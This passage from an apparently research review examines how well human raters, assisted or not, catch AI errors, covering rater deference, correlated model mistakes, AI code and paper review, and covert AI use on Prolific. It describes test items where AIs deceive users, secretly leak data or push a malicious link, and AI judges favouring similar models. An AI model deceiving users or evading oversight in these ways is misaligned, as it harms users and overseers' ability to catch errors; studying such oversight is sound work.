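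When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did significantly better than the people using the models at naming conditions and about as well at choosing an action.

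Part of the loss happened because people described the case badly, as Chang's participants did with exam questions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations.

People also failed to use good suggestions once they had them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final answers listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so their own judgement was only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Raters could easily have the same problem, because a rater who gets several critiques, some of them mistaken, has to make the same kind of selection.

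These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably produce better questions and fewer bad suggestions. That would improve the advice without making people better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

### Whether the person or the AI is stronger

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

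One of the pooled studies used the same design, the same kind of participants and an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI on it. If so, subject knowledge helps people both do a task and supervise an AI on it. The evidence comes mostly from comparing different experiments, so other differences between them could explain some of the pattern. Still, the pattern is discouraging for sandwiching, where the model is by design stronger than the non-expert and weaker than the expert. It suggests that an expert with the model would do better than either alone, while a non-expert with the same model would do worse than the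 model alone.

The type of participant made no significant difference in their analysis. That fits the idea that a person's ability relative to the AI matters more than a professional label. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, dermatologists correctly identified 70.6% of nail disorders, while four chatbots averaged 25.0%. But on the skin photographs that Groh and colleagues used, dermatologists scored lower than even the ordinary AI.

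*AutoAnalysis*, a later and larger analysis that covers generative AI, partly differs in its findings about participants. Crowdworkers, who do small jobs online and resemble many raters, gained less from AI than other people did. Gains over people working alone were also larger where the AI was stronger than the person, so a non-expert can benefit most from an assistant when the developer has the least reason to keep the non-expert. Combinations in which people and AI handled separate parts of the work tended to show larger gains or smaller losses. *AutoAnalysis* treats such patterns as ideas for further experiments.

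### Matching the expert, copying the AI or falling short of it

A good score from an assisted non-expert can mean quite different things, depending on how the AI does by itself. The studies with all three figures look like this:

| Task | Non-expert with AI | Expert without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease, ordinary AI | 22% | 27% | 47% |
| Skin disease, improved AI | 31% | 27% | 84% |
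| Chest X-rays, internal medicine doctors (AUC) | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.976 (other cases) |
| Stroke treatment, junior doctors | 85% | 67% | up to 85% (other cases) |
| Biology, a benchmark where novices beat experts | 41% | 31% | 41% |
| Biology, the benchmark where experts led | 25% | 33% | 49% |

In four of the six rows, the assisted non-expert matches or beats the expert on overall accuracy. That result matters to a clinic with no radiologist, because a doctor has to be responsible for the patient whatever the software reports. A developer that wants labels already has the AI's answers, so it also needs the non-expert to correct the AI's mistakes about as well as the expert does, which overall accuracy can't measure. Groh and colleagues examined wrong suggestions, but they measured how much each group's accuracy changed, not whether assisted generalists caught as many of the AI's errors as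 dermatologists would.

The stroke result looks more like people passing on the AI's answer. Junior specialists, junior non-specialists and senior non-specialists scored between 60% and 67% alone, and all three groups scored between 83% and 85% with the model. The best version of the AI system had scored 85% on earlier cases from the same hospital, so doctors who simply followed its recommendations would score about the same. But equal scores don't prove copying, because people can also correct some of the AI's wrong answers and change just as many right ones to wrong. That may be what happened on the biology benchmark where novices and models both scored 41%, since most of those novices said they had tried to check the models' answers. Only an item-by-item comparison of the answers could show whether people copied the AI or made changes that cancelled out.

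The most common result in the table is that assisted novices score lower than the AI, sometimes even when they beat the experts. Generalists with the improved skin AI scored four points higher than dermatologists but 53 points lower than the AI. On the biology benchmark where experts beat assisted novices by eight points, the novices would have beaten the experts by 16 points if they had copied the models' answers. The one clear exception among Zhang's benchmarks is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which assisted novices scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. However, a few participants had found some of those questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that benchmark early.

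## Do raters take over the assistant's mistakes?

In the summer of 2026, Shi and colleagues compared raters' answers with an AI's on each of 3,957 items from eight datasets. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Three people judged each item without help, three with one AI assistant and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

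The items resemble work that AI companies give to raters. In some, raters judge whether an AI's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out or refuse an instruction. In others, they choose the better of two chatbot replies, and the correct answer is the one the original user preferred. The rest cover facts, cultural knowledge, reasoning puzzles, fairness, and records of AI agents that may have secretly done something harmful.

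One assistant used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write and rank up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. Raters saw the answers in random order, without ranks or confidence scores, which the researchers hoped would make them less likely to defer to Sonnet's top-ranked answer. The other assistant used Gemini 3 Flash to split the task into smaller questions and answer each one several times. If enough of the attempts agreed, the rater saw that answer already filled in and could edit it. Otherwise, the rater had to supply the answer.

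### Fewer corrections at almost the same accuracy

Panels scored 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. Judging by these totals, the assistants made little difference. The totals conceal large changes in opposite directions:

| Panel | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Error correlation φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 0.39 |
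| With Sonnet's suggestions | 84% | 20.6% | 0.62 |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 0.41 |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 89% | 21.8% | 0.68 |

Of the about 1,370 items that Sonnet alone got wrong, unassisted panels got about 500 right and panels with Sonnet's suggestions got about 280 right. The assisted panels' total score hardly changed, because the loss of about 220 right answers was mostly offset by a gain of about 190 on the other items. Compared with unassisted panels, panels with Gemini's subtasks got about 210 fewer right answers on the items Gemini got wrong and about 290 more on the rest.

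The last column is calculated from the other figures with the formula for φ given earlier. On a slightly smaller set of items, Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between unassisted panels and the models, and of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. After people read Sonnet's suggestions, their errors overlapped with Sonnet's about as much as those of Gemini, a model from another company, did.

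Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. Unassisted panels correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed robot plans that were unsafe. That fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. Both assistants made panels more accurate on the safe plans, so they seem to have made people more willing to let the robot proceed.

### Why raters passed over the right suggestion

Sonnet sometimes listed the right answer but ranked a wrong one first. In these cases, among raters who chose one of the listed answers, only 11% picked the right one on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about chatbot replies. Raters never saw the ranking, so it can't have influenced them directly.

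Part of the explanation is that these items were hard for people even without assistance. Unassisted panels corrected only about 28% and 36% of Sonnet's errors on the same two datasets. The rationales probably account for some of the remaining difference. In one conversation, an AI told a user that people of the user's demographic were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which presumes that the user is male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. The answer key labels that second message deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet stated flatly that the message was truthful in its rationale for the wrong answer, but hedged its rationale for the right answer with "one could argue". Two of the three assisted raters chose the wrong answer. Hiding the ranking may achieve little if the wording reveals it, although the study did not test this.

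Raters could also follow a suggestion they doubted. In another item, an AI trading agent bought shares after an insider tip and then disclosed the tip's role in its report. All three unassisted raters correctly judged the report not deceptive, while all three assisted raters accepted Sonnet's wrong answer. The assisted raters were less confident on average than the unassisted raters.

With Gemini's subtasks, raters mostly reviewed the model's work instead of contributing their own. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. The subtasks could also cause mistakes that the model itself did not make. For one question, raters had to name a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini answered correctly on its own, but the three raters who used its subtasks each started from a different fact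 that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director.

Developers could make this problem worse by training assistants on raters' approval. Wen and colleagues reported that such training can make wrong answers more convincing, but flaws in their experiment leave the size of the effect uncertain.

### How much the comparison can prove

Shi and colleagues describe their results as observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in ability. That risk is greatest on the robot tasks, where 11 people made all 1,920 unassisted judgements. But a weaker group would normally do worse on all kinds of items. Both assisted groups did better than the unassisted one where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, which is the pattern copying would produce.

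The budget allowed for only one model per method, so the experiment can't show whether suggestions or subtasks are safer. The assistants also had no web search, which the models did have when the researchers tested them alone on factual and cultural questions. The lack of search probably explains much of the worst result, a 26-point fall in accuracy on factual questions with Sonnet's suggestions. But both assistants raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the fairness questions.

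Some of the mistakes that raters took over may not have been mistakes. The researchers read one transcript in which raters had apparently been wrong to follow the model's verdict of "suspicious", and found that the AI agent had leaked the data, which matched the model's description. The answer key seems to record whether the agent's hidden task succeeded, not whether its behaviour was suspicious. Raters of the chatbot replies did not see the earlier conversation, so they could reasonably disagree with the original user.

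The researchers also chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several others because models got almost everything right. Unassisted people could correct Sonnet on 12.7% of the items in the chosen datasets, but that share may be much smaller in everyday rating work.

### Suggestions on the items an AI finds hardest

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, several of the same researchers had already tried giving raters suggestions from GPT-5-mini. They chose 191 items on which the model was least confident and showed raters its two likeliest answers with brief explanations. On the 122 items they kept for testing, individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%, a gain of four items.

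Most of the gain came from raters adopting correct suggestions. They adopted suggestions 77% of the time when the model's main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they had only a slight ability to tell good advice from bad. This fits the earlier result that accuracy rose significantly only where the model was right.

Unlike the later study, this one didn't find that suggestions reduced corrections. Unassisted raters were right on fewer than one in five of the items the model got wrong, so there were fewer correct answers to lose, and the second suggestion was sometimes correct. The unassisted group may also have copied some answers from AI, because the rules let participants consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them entirely.

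The researchers then tried routing on a larger set of 952 items, using raters who saw no suggestions. Accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference of about four items. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting a real effect that small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

Dividing items into subtasks failed badly on the 17 low-confidence test items that asked whether an AI was behaving suspiciously. Unassisted panels got nine right, and the system that combined raters' and the model's subtask answers got none. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while giving gardening advice. GPT-5-mini divided the item into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and cats. None were about the tutor's behaviour, so a rater could have answered all ten correctly without considering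 the link.

### Experts and planted scores

Specialists also miss an assistant's errors. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had twelve people with teaching experience score twelve videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and its reasons, recorded how much they agreed with each score, and could change their own scores.

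The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They analysed 26 of these planted errors and left out any that an expert could not have checked from the video. The instructions warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but did not mention the planted errors.

The experts disagreed with a planted wrong score 44% of the time and with a correct score 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They could tell good scores from bad ones to some extent, but they missed more than half of the planted errors even though the task invited them to look for mistakes.

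An expert can leave a wrong score unchallenged without adopting it. The experts changed only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, so at most about one rating in five can have moved towards the error. They changed 17% where the AI was right. They had already committed to a score and mostly kept it, whatever the AI's score was.

The AI's unaltered scores seemed to help a little. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but one researcher had set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against references built only from the experts' own first ratings. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the gain may come from practice.

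The kind of expertise a rater has matters. In a video on cell division, the narrator places the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI noticed the error, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The experts had years of teaching experience but didn't know the biology, so on this point they were in the same position as any other rater who depends on the assistant.

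### An assistant from another developer

An assistant can also fail by sharing the errors of the model under review. A model that has learned a wrong dose limit for paracetamol may write a dangerous answer and then, as the rater's assistant, fail to flag it. Using another company's model as the assistant will help only if the two models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make the same mistakes, using 71 models and multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model sold by Google and one sold by Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than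 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A company that buys a second model therefore can't always tell whether it is independent of the first.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models will agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with

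$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

where $c_{obs}$ is how often two models agree, taking account of the probability each gives to every option, and $c_{exp}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Independent models score zero and identical ones that are fully certain of their answers score one. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

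More recent results suggest that shared errors persist. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) covers only 46 science questions, but it reports that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of them wrong, and that the errors GPT-4.1 shared with Claude were often confident. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

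These figures probably overstate how much models share real misconceptions. Some wrong options are tempting to everyone, including people. And if an answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake, which would also make accurate models look more alike.

In the study with Sonnet and Gemini, Gemini alone was right on about 24% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, and unassisted panels were right on about 37%. The unassisted panels were no more accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. Panels that had seen Sonnet's suggestions corrected about 21%, slightly fewer than Gemini. A second company's model is therefore somewhat independent of the first, but an unassisted person is more independent, and loses much of that independence after seeing the first model's answers.

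### When Claude and Codex review each other's code

A different model may still be a poor reviewer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solve 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's without running them, and had to return a complete program, either unchanged or corrected. A program counted as working if it passed hidden tests.

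| Who wrote the program | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Review by a model from another company helped Codex but hurt Claude. Claude, the stronger model, repaired 26 of Codex's 33 failed programs and broke five that had worked. Codex repaired three of Claude's ten failures and broke 13 working programs. Codex also repaired 21 of its own failures. The reviewer's strength mattered more than whether it came from another company, though Xiang and colleagues note that their design can't fully separate the effect of the models' strength from that of their order.

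The set-up may have encouraged harmful changes, because it never asked the reviewer to decide whether a program needed changing before returning one. In one case, Codex replaced a working method with a new one that failed. The experiment had no human raters, who could have rejected such a change. A rater who can't judge the code could easily do worse with a weaker assistant from another company than with no assistant.

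A second company's model might be most useful where specialist knowledge is needed, because companies may train on different material. Zietsman (2026), who ran the small tests of domain-specific bugs described earlier, also planted five bugs for four reviewers: Claude, Codex, Gemini, and an Amazon tool built on a Claude model. Each reviewed every function five times. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap every time, but the other three never did, and Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule. None of the four reviewers caught a bug in the order of medical diagnosis codes, in 20 attempts in total.

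The five bugs were chosen to expose this kind of failure, so they can't show how often it happens. They suggest that another company's model can fill some gaps, but that some conventions may be so obscure that every model misses them. A rater without the specialist knowledge would then get the same wrong reassurance from each assistant.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-tested remedy is to show raters evidence without a verdict. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, this helped new raters but not practised ones. It also works only when a rater can understand the evidence.

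Asking people to judge before they see any advice is easy to try, but the evidence for it is indirect. Dong's experts and Groh's doctors both gave an answer first, and both rarely replaced it with a wrong one from the AI. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer immediately. Recchia's freelancers also stated their view before reading GPT-4's answer, but on average they still became more confident in its mistakes. Shi and colleagues recommend testing the method, based on earlier psychological research, but did not test it.

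The main advantage of having raters answer both before and after they see the assistant's advice may be that the developer gets one label that the assistant could not have influenced and one that it could. The developer can then send the items where the two differ to a specialist, or train on the first label wherever tests show that raters copy the AI's errors. This works even if raters are easily persuaded. However, they have to do the whole task unaided first, which gives up most of the time that assistance might have saved. A rater who would not notice the overdose in the paracetamol answer without help will also get the first label wrong.

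Changes to the presentation or the instructions have worked less well. Hiding Sonnet's ranking and confidence did not stop the loss of corrections, and Dong's experts missed most of the planted errors despite explicit warnings. Choosing sceptical raters might help. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants corrected an AI's labels for tables of emissions data, and those who viewed AI more favourably left more of its errors in place. But this is a correlation, and more than half of the participants did not answer the survey about their attitudes. The accuracy of the AI's labels on the first three screens had no effect on how participants treated the next seven, so early errors did not make them more careful.

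Routing can limit the damage because raters see fewer items, but it has seldom been more accurate than using the better judge for everything. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairs of judges. Even with the rule that did best on the test items in each case, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better judge's. Comparing confidence is especially bad at catching errors that the AI makes confidently. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so a rule that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer. To find such errors, a developer would have to ask unassisted people to rate a random sample of the items on which the AI seems sure.

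When the problem is a missing convention, someone can write it down. In one of his tests, Zietsman first gave Claude descriptions that stated the rule each function should follow. He replaced them with neutral ones when he realised that Claude could compare the code with the rule. Automatic checks based on the rules caught every planted bug, although whoever wrote the checks already knew where the bugs were. Raters could also compare items with written rules, and might then need less specialist knowledge to judge each one, but a specialist would have to know which rules to write.

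## AI reviewers in working projects, journals and rating pipelines

AI models already review real work alongside specialists. Software companies run AI reviewers on thousands of code changes a day, scientists use them on papers, and data firms use them to check what their contributors write. The errors in these settings occur naturally and have real consequences, and many of the people involved have had months to learn when to ignore the tool. But nobody has a full list of the bugs in a working program, so researchers usually measure how people responded to a comment rather than whether it was right. Teams also choose when to use AI review, so better code among those that use it may only mean that careful teams adopted it first.

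### Human and AI comments on the same code

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compares human reviewers with ChatGPT (GPT-4 Turbo) on 179 pull requests from open-source projects. The human reviewers had written 447 comments asking for improvements. The researchers gave ChatGPT each file and its changes, and asked it to list any issues.

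ChatGPT made the same recommendation as the human reviewer in 45 cases, or 10%. The figure is 23% if it includes cases where ChatGPT identified the same problem but was vague or suggested a different solution. ChatGPT also made 1,189 comments that matched no human comment. The researchers read 292 of these and felt able to judge 269. They found 43% of those 269 meaningful, 25% not meaningful and 32% too generic to be much use.

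In one of the meaningful comments, ChatGPT caught a bug that the human reviewers had missed. The code should have shortened two long lists of domain names, but it stored the second shortened list under the first one's name. But ChatGPT missed every faulty if-condition that people had found.

The study had no second human review to compare with the 10% figure, and two people reviewing the same code might not agree much either, so the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT was a poor reviewer. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model. It got worse when the researchers gave it more of the surrounding code, matching 4% of the human comments and finding nothing wrong with 56% of the pull requests. By contrast, the newer OpenAI reviewer described earlier improved with access to the whole code base.

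The three researchers could not judge 23 of the comments, even though they all knew both programming languages well. Judging these comments would have taken deep knowledge of the project and of what the developer intended, which a paid rater would usually lack too.

### How developers answer an AI reviewer

Developers on a project do have that knowledge, and their replies show how they judge AI comments. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, collected 31,073 replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, from 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. The researchers classified 297 replies by hand, checked GPT-5.1 against them, and then used it to classify most of the replies.

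| Developer's response | Share of comments with a reply |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment | 36.4% |
| Asked colleagues about it | 7.3% |
| Rejected it as a false alarm | 24.4% |
| Rejected it because the design was deliberate | 13.3% |
| Rejected it as a matter of preference | 10.3% |
| Rejected it as outside the scope of the change | 5.7% |
| Rejected it as redundant | 2.6% |

These figures cover only the 9% of CodeRabbit's comments that got a reply. A developer who agrees may fix the code without answering, and one who disagrees may ignore the comment, so the acceptance rate for all comments could be much higher or lower.

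In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a web page would keep loading more results forever. The developer replied that the server decides whether there is another page, so this could not happen. Someone who didn't know how the server worked would have had little reason to doubt the warning.

The share of comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month. Among the rejected comments, the share that developers called invalid fell, while the share that conflicted with their intentions or preferences rose. If that continues, people judging a comment will less often need to work out whether the problem exists and will more often need to know what the project is trying to do.

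### Why an accepted comment is not a caught bug

Companies that run AI reviewers tend to publish how often people act on the comments. Trębacz and colleagues give a figure for OpenAI, and *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) gives one for the software company Atlassian. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports only how often engineers mark a finding as wrong. Alenezi's *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a figure from the manufacturer Beko.

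| AI reviewer | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Comments after which the author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Atlassian | Comments that engineers resolved in the code | 38.7% (human comments: 44.5%) |
| Beko | Comments that developers resolved | 73.8% |
| Anthropic | Findings that engineers marked incorrect | under 1% |

Google's 7.5% figure instead measures the share of reviewers' comments that authors addressed by applying an edit a model had suggested.

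None of these numbers measures how many bugs were caught. A developer may change the code to settle a point of style, or because agreeing is quicker than arguing, and the change may not fix the problem. Alenezi gives the example of a function that accepts −3 as a quantity when it should reject everything below one. The first change only reformats the line, but the review software marks the comment as outdated, so it looks closed from then on. The second change rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The third makes the function work properly, until a fourth, in another part of the program, lets zero through again.

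Alenezi tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once its line has changed. On artificial revision histories, the rule wrongly marked 72.9% of the remaining problems as resolved. Alenezi built the histories to include partial and temporary repairs, so the figure doesn't measure how common such mistakes are in real projects.

Acceptance rates also don't count the problems the reviewer missed. A tool that commented only on obvious typing errors could score close to 100%. Trębacz and colleagues report that merged changes now need fewer follow-up fixes, which is closer to the right measure, but they give no figures. They also warn that teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

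Anthropic describes one clear catch, in which a one-line change looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem. Anthropic calls the failure easy to read past but obvious once pointed out. The case for assistance is strongest for this sort of error, though the person who found it obvious was an engineer who knew the service.

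### Reviewers who know the code and reviewers who don't

Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, watched ten developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, each review two real pull requests with an AI assistant. The assistant began one review with a summary and a list of possible problems, and in the other it only answered questions. Four of the developers belonged to the team that owned the code.

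Most developers preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some said that when they knew the code well, they would rather look for themselves and ask questions as needed. One developer worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's list and missing something else, as happened in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. Others had trouble picking out the important findings in a long summary.

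The study had only ten participants and measured their opinions, not how many errors they found. Still, their preference raises a concern about using non-experts. Participants wanted the AI to lead when they didn't know the code, which is when they are least able to see what it has left out.

### Forty-five scientists judge the reviewers

Scientific papers allow a better test because specialists can judge each criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the human reviewers' pre-publication reports. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same early versions the human reviewers had seen. The models could read the supplementary files and code and search the web, but not the publisher's site.

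The researchers divided the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Forty-five scientists, each matched to papers in their own field, spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
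| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant.

Limiting each AI review to five criticisms probably helped the models, although the researchers regard it as a handicap. The models could leave out minor points, while the human reviewers averaged almost nine criticisms each. The best human reviewer made about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards as GPT-5.2 did. All 82 papers were later published, so the study can't show how well the models would recognise a paper that nobody should publish.

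About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. Of these, 82% were correct and 48% met all three standards, so roughly one AI criticism in eight was both fully sound and new. Many of the AI's strengths were in laborious checks that human reviewers had the knowledge but not the time to do, such as testing statistical assumptions or comparing a paper with its code. In one physics paper, GPT-5.2 noticed that an equation in the text did not match the published algorithm. The scientist who judged this criticism was impressed, and admitted to not regularly reading the code because it takes too long.

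One person's review covered only about 26% of the points in another person's, and a single AI review covered 27%. The 10% overlap between ChatGPT and code reviewers should therefore be compared with how little human reviewers overlap with each other. When criticisms from two AI reviews of the same paper were paired, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviews. Three AI reviews together covered 46% of the human points, so a journal that replaced its whole panel with AI would lose about half of them.

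### Could a non-expert have spotted the bad criticisms?

No non-experts judged the criticisms, but the AI's mistakes suggest what kinds of errors they would have had to catch. Claude complained that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, but the paper described the correction in its methods section. A patient non-expert could have found the passage if they recognised that an equation adjusting the model to past measurements was the correction Claude said was missing.

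GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for not including enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The detail was missing, but the expert explained that physicists at CERN keep such material within the collaboration and that nobody expects them to publish it. A non-expert could have read the whole manuscript without learning this, and would probably have found the criticism reasonable.

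Mistakes like the second were more common. The scientists wrote 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews. In 100 of them, the AI either didn't know what the field considers normal or made demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope. Only 37 concerned content that the AI had wrongly called missing.

Even specialists often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Two scientists independently judged 908 criticisms and agreed 86% of the time on whether they were correct, but most were correct, which makes agreement likely. The published figures imply that when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. Some of these disagreements may have been about wording, because a criticism also had to be clear to count as correct.

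By the same figures, a person who approved every criticism without reading it would have agreed with a given scientist about 89% of the time. A company that chose raters by their overall agreement with experts could therefore hire people who never catch a mistake.

### Checks on expert-written training data

AI companies have published little about how their own raters use assistance. One published example is OpenAI's recheck of ChatGPT training data with CriticGPT. Scale, a firm that sells training data to AI developers, has described another, in which contributors write answers to PhD-level problems. Two experts solve each problem separately and discuss any disagreement, and another person does a final check.

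Scale added a debate between AI models to this process. Two models solve the problem independently and debate if they disagree with each other or with the contributor's answer, and a third model decides. Scale reports that the debate caught 82% of wrong answers on a set of its own problems, compared with 23% for a single model. The debate also flagged correct answers more often, by an average of 29 percentage points across Scale's tests.

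That increase matters because most answers are correct. Suppose these figures apply and 90 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The debate would catch about 53 more wrong answers than a single model, but would also flag about 264 more correct ones. An expert would have to sort the flagged answers because the problems are so hard.

When Scale ran the debate just before the final human check, the share of answers that the final reviewer flagged fell from 9% to 1%. Scale presents this as a fall in errors, and it may be right. But the share would also fall if reviewers checked AI-approved answers less carefully, and Scale gives no separate count of the remaining errors.

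Scale also gave contributors hints while they worked, without revealing the answer. Only 15% engaged with the hints, and the firm reports that 87% of that group changed a wrong answer to the right one. It doesn't report how many right answers people changed to wrong ones. Since these contributors were specialists, the result suggests that assistance can improve expert work but offers little evidence on whether it can replace experts.

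### Raters who use AI on their own

Raters can also use AI that they weren't offered. This would make any comparison between assisted and unassisted groups less reliable, because some of the "unassisted" answers would come from an AI.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured this on Prolific, the website where Shi and colleagues recruited raters. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly, and matched them with 712,930 pieces of work those people submitted between December 2022 and February 2026.

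About 68% had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no sign of an increase over time. 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted work, and even they used it on only about 6% of their submissions, an estimate based on how much the overall rate falls without them. Researchers noticed little of this and paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly banned AI and the researchers had made a payment decision.

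If AI supplied 1% of the answers from supposedly unassisted raters, the effect on most experiments would be tiny. For example, if the raters would score 60% on their own and the AI scores 90%, their measured score would be 60.3%. But earlier studies of single tasks put the rate as high as 35%, which would raise the score to 70.5%. An assistant that actually lifted raters from 60% to 75% would then seem to add only 4.5 points.

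Rating difficult AI outputs may be closer to the second case. People used ChatGPT more on longer and better-paid tasks, and about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not check. Sehgal and colleagues may also have missed some AI use, because they saw only ChatGPT and three-quarters of these people used another AI service more than once a month. But the sample excluded people who never use ChatGPT, so the rate for Prolific as a whole could be lower.

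### Where experts' attention goes

In these settings, AI review takes over some of the searching that experts used to do or had no time to do. Experts still have to judge what the AI finds, which can take more time than the AI saves. Crupi and colleagues expect AI comments to slow code review, because people still have to inspect the code themselves and must also check the comments. They add that better code may make up for the extra time later.

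Anthropic introduced its AI code reviewer after the amount of code per engineer had tripled in a year and many changes were getting only a quick look. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and a person still has to approve each change. Here the AI mostly does work that experts were neglecting. The AAAI conference ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting, and Kim, Yoon and colleagues report that participants found the reviews useful.

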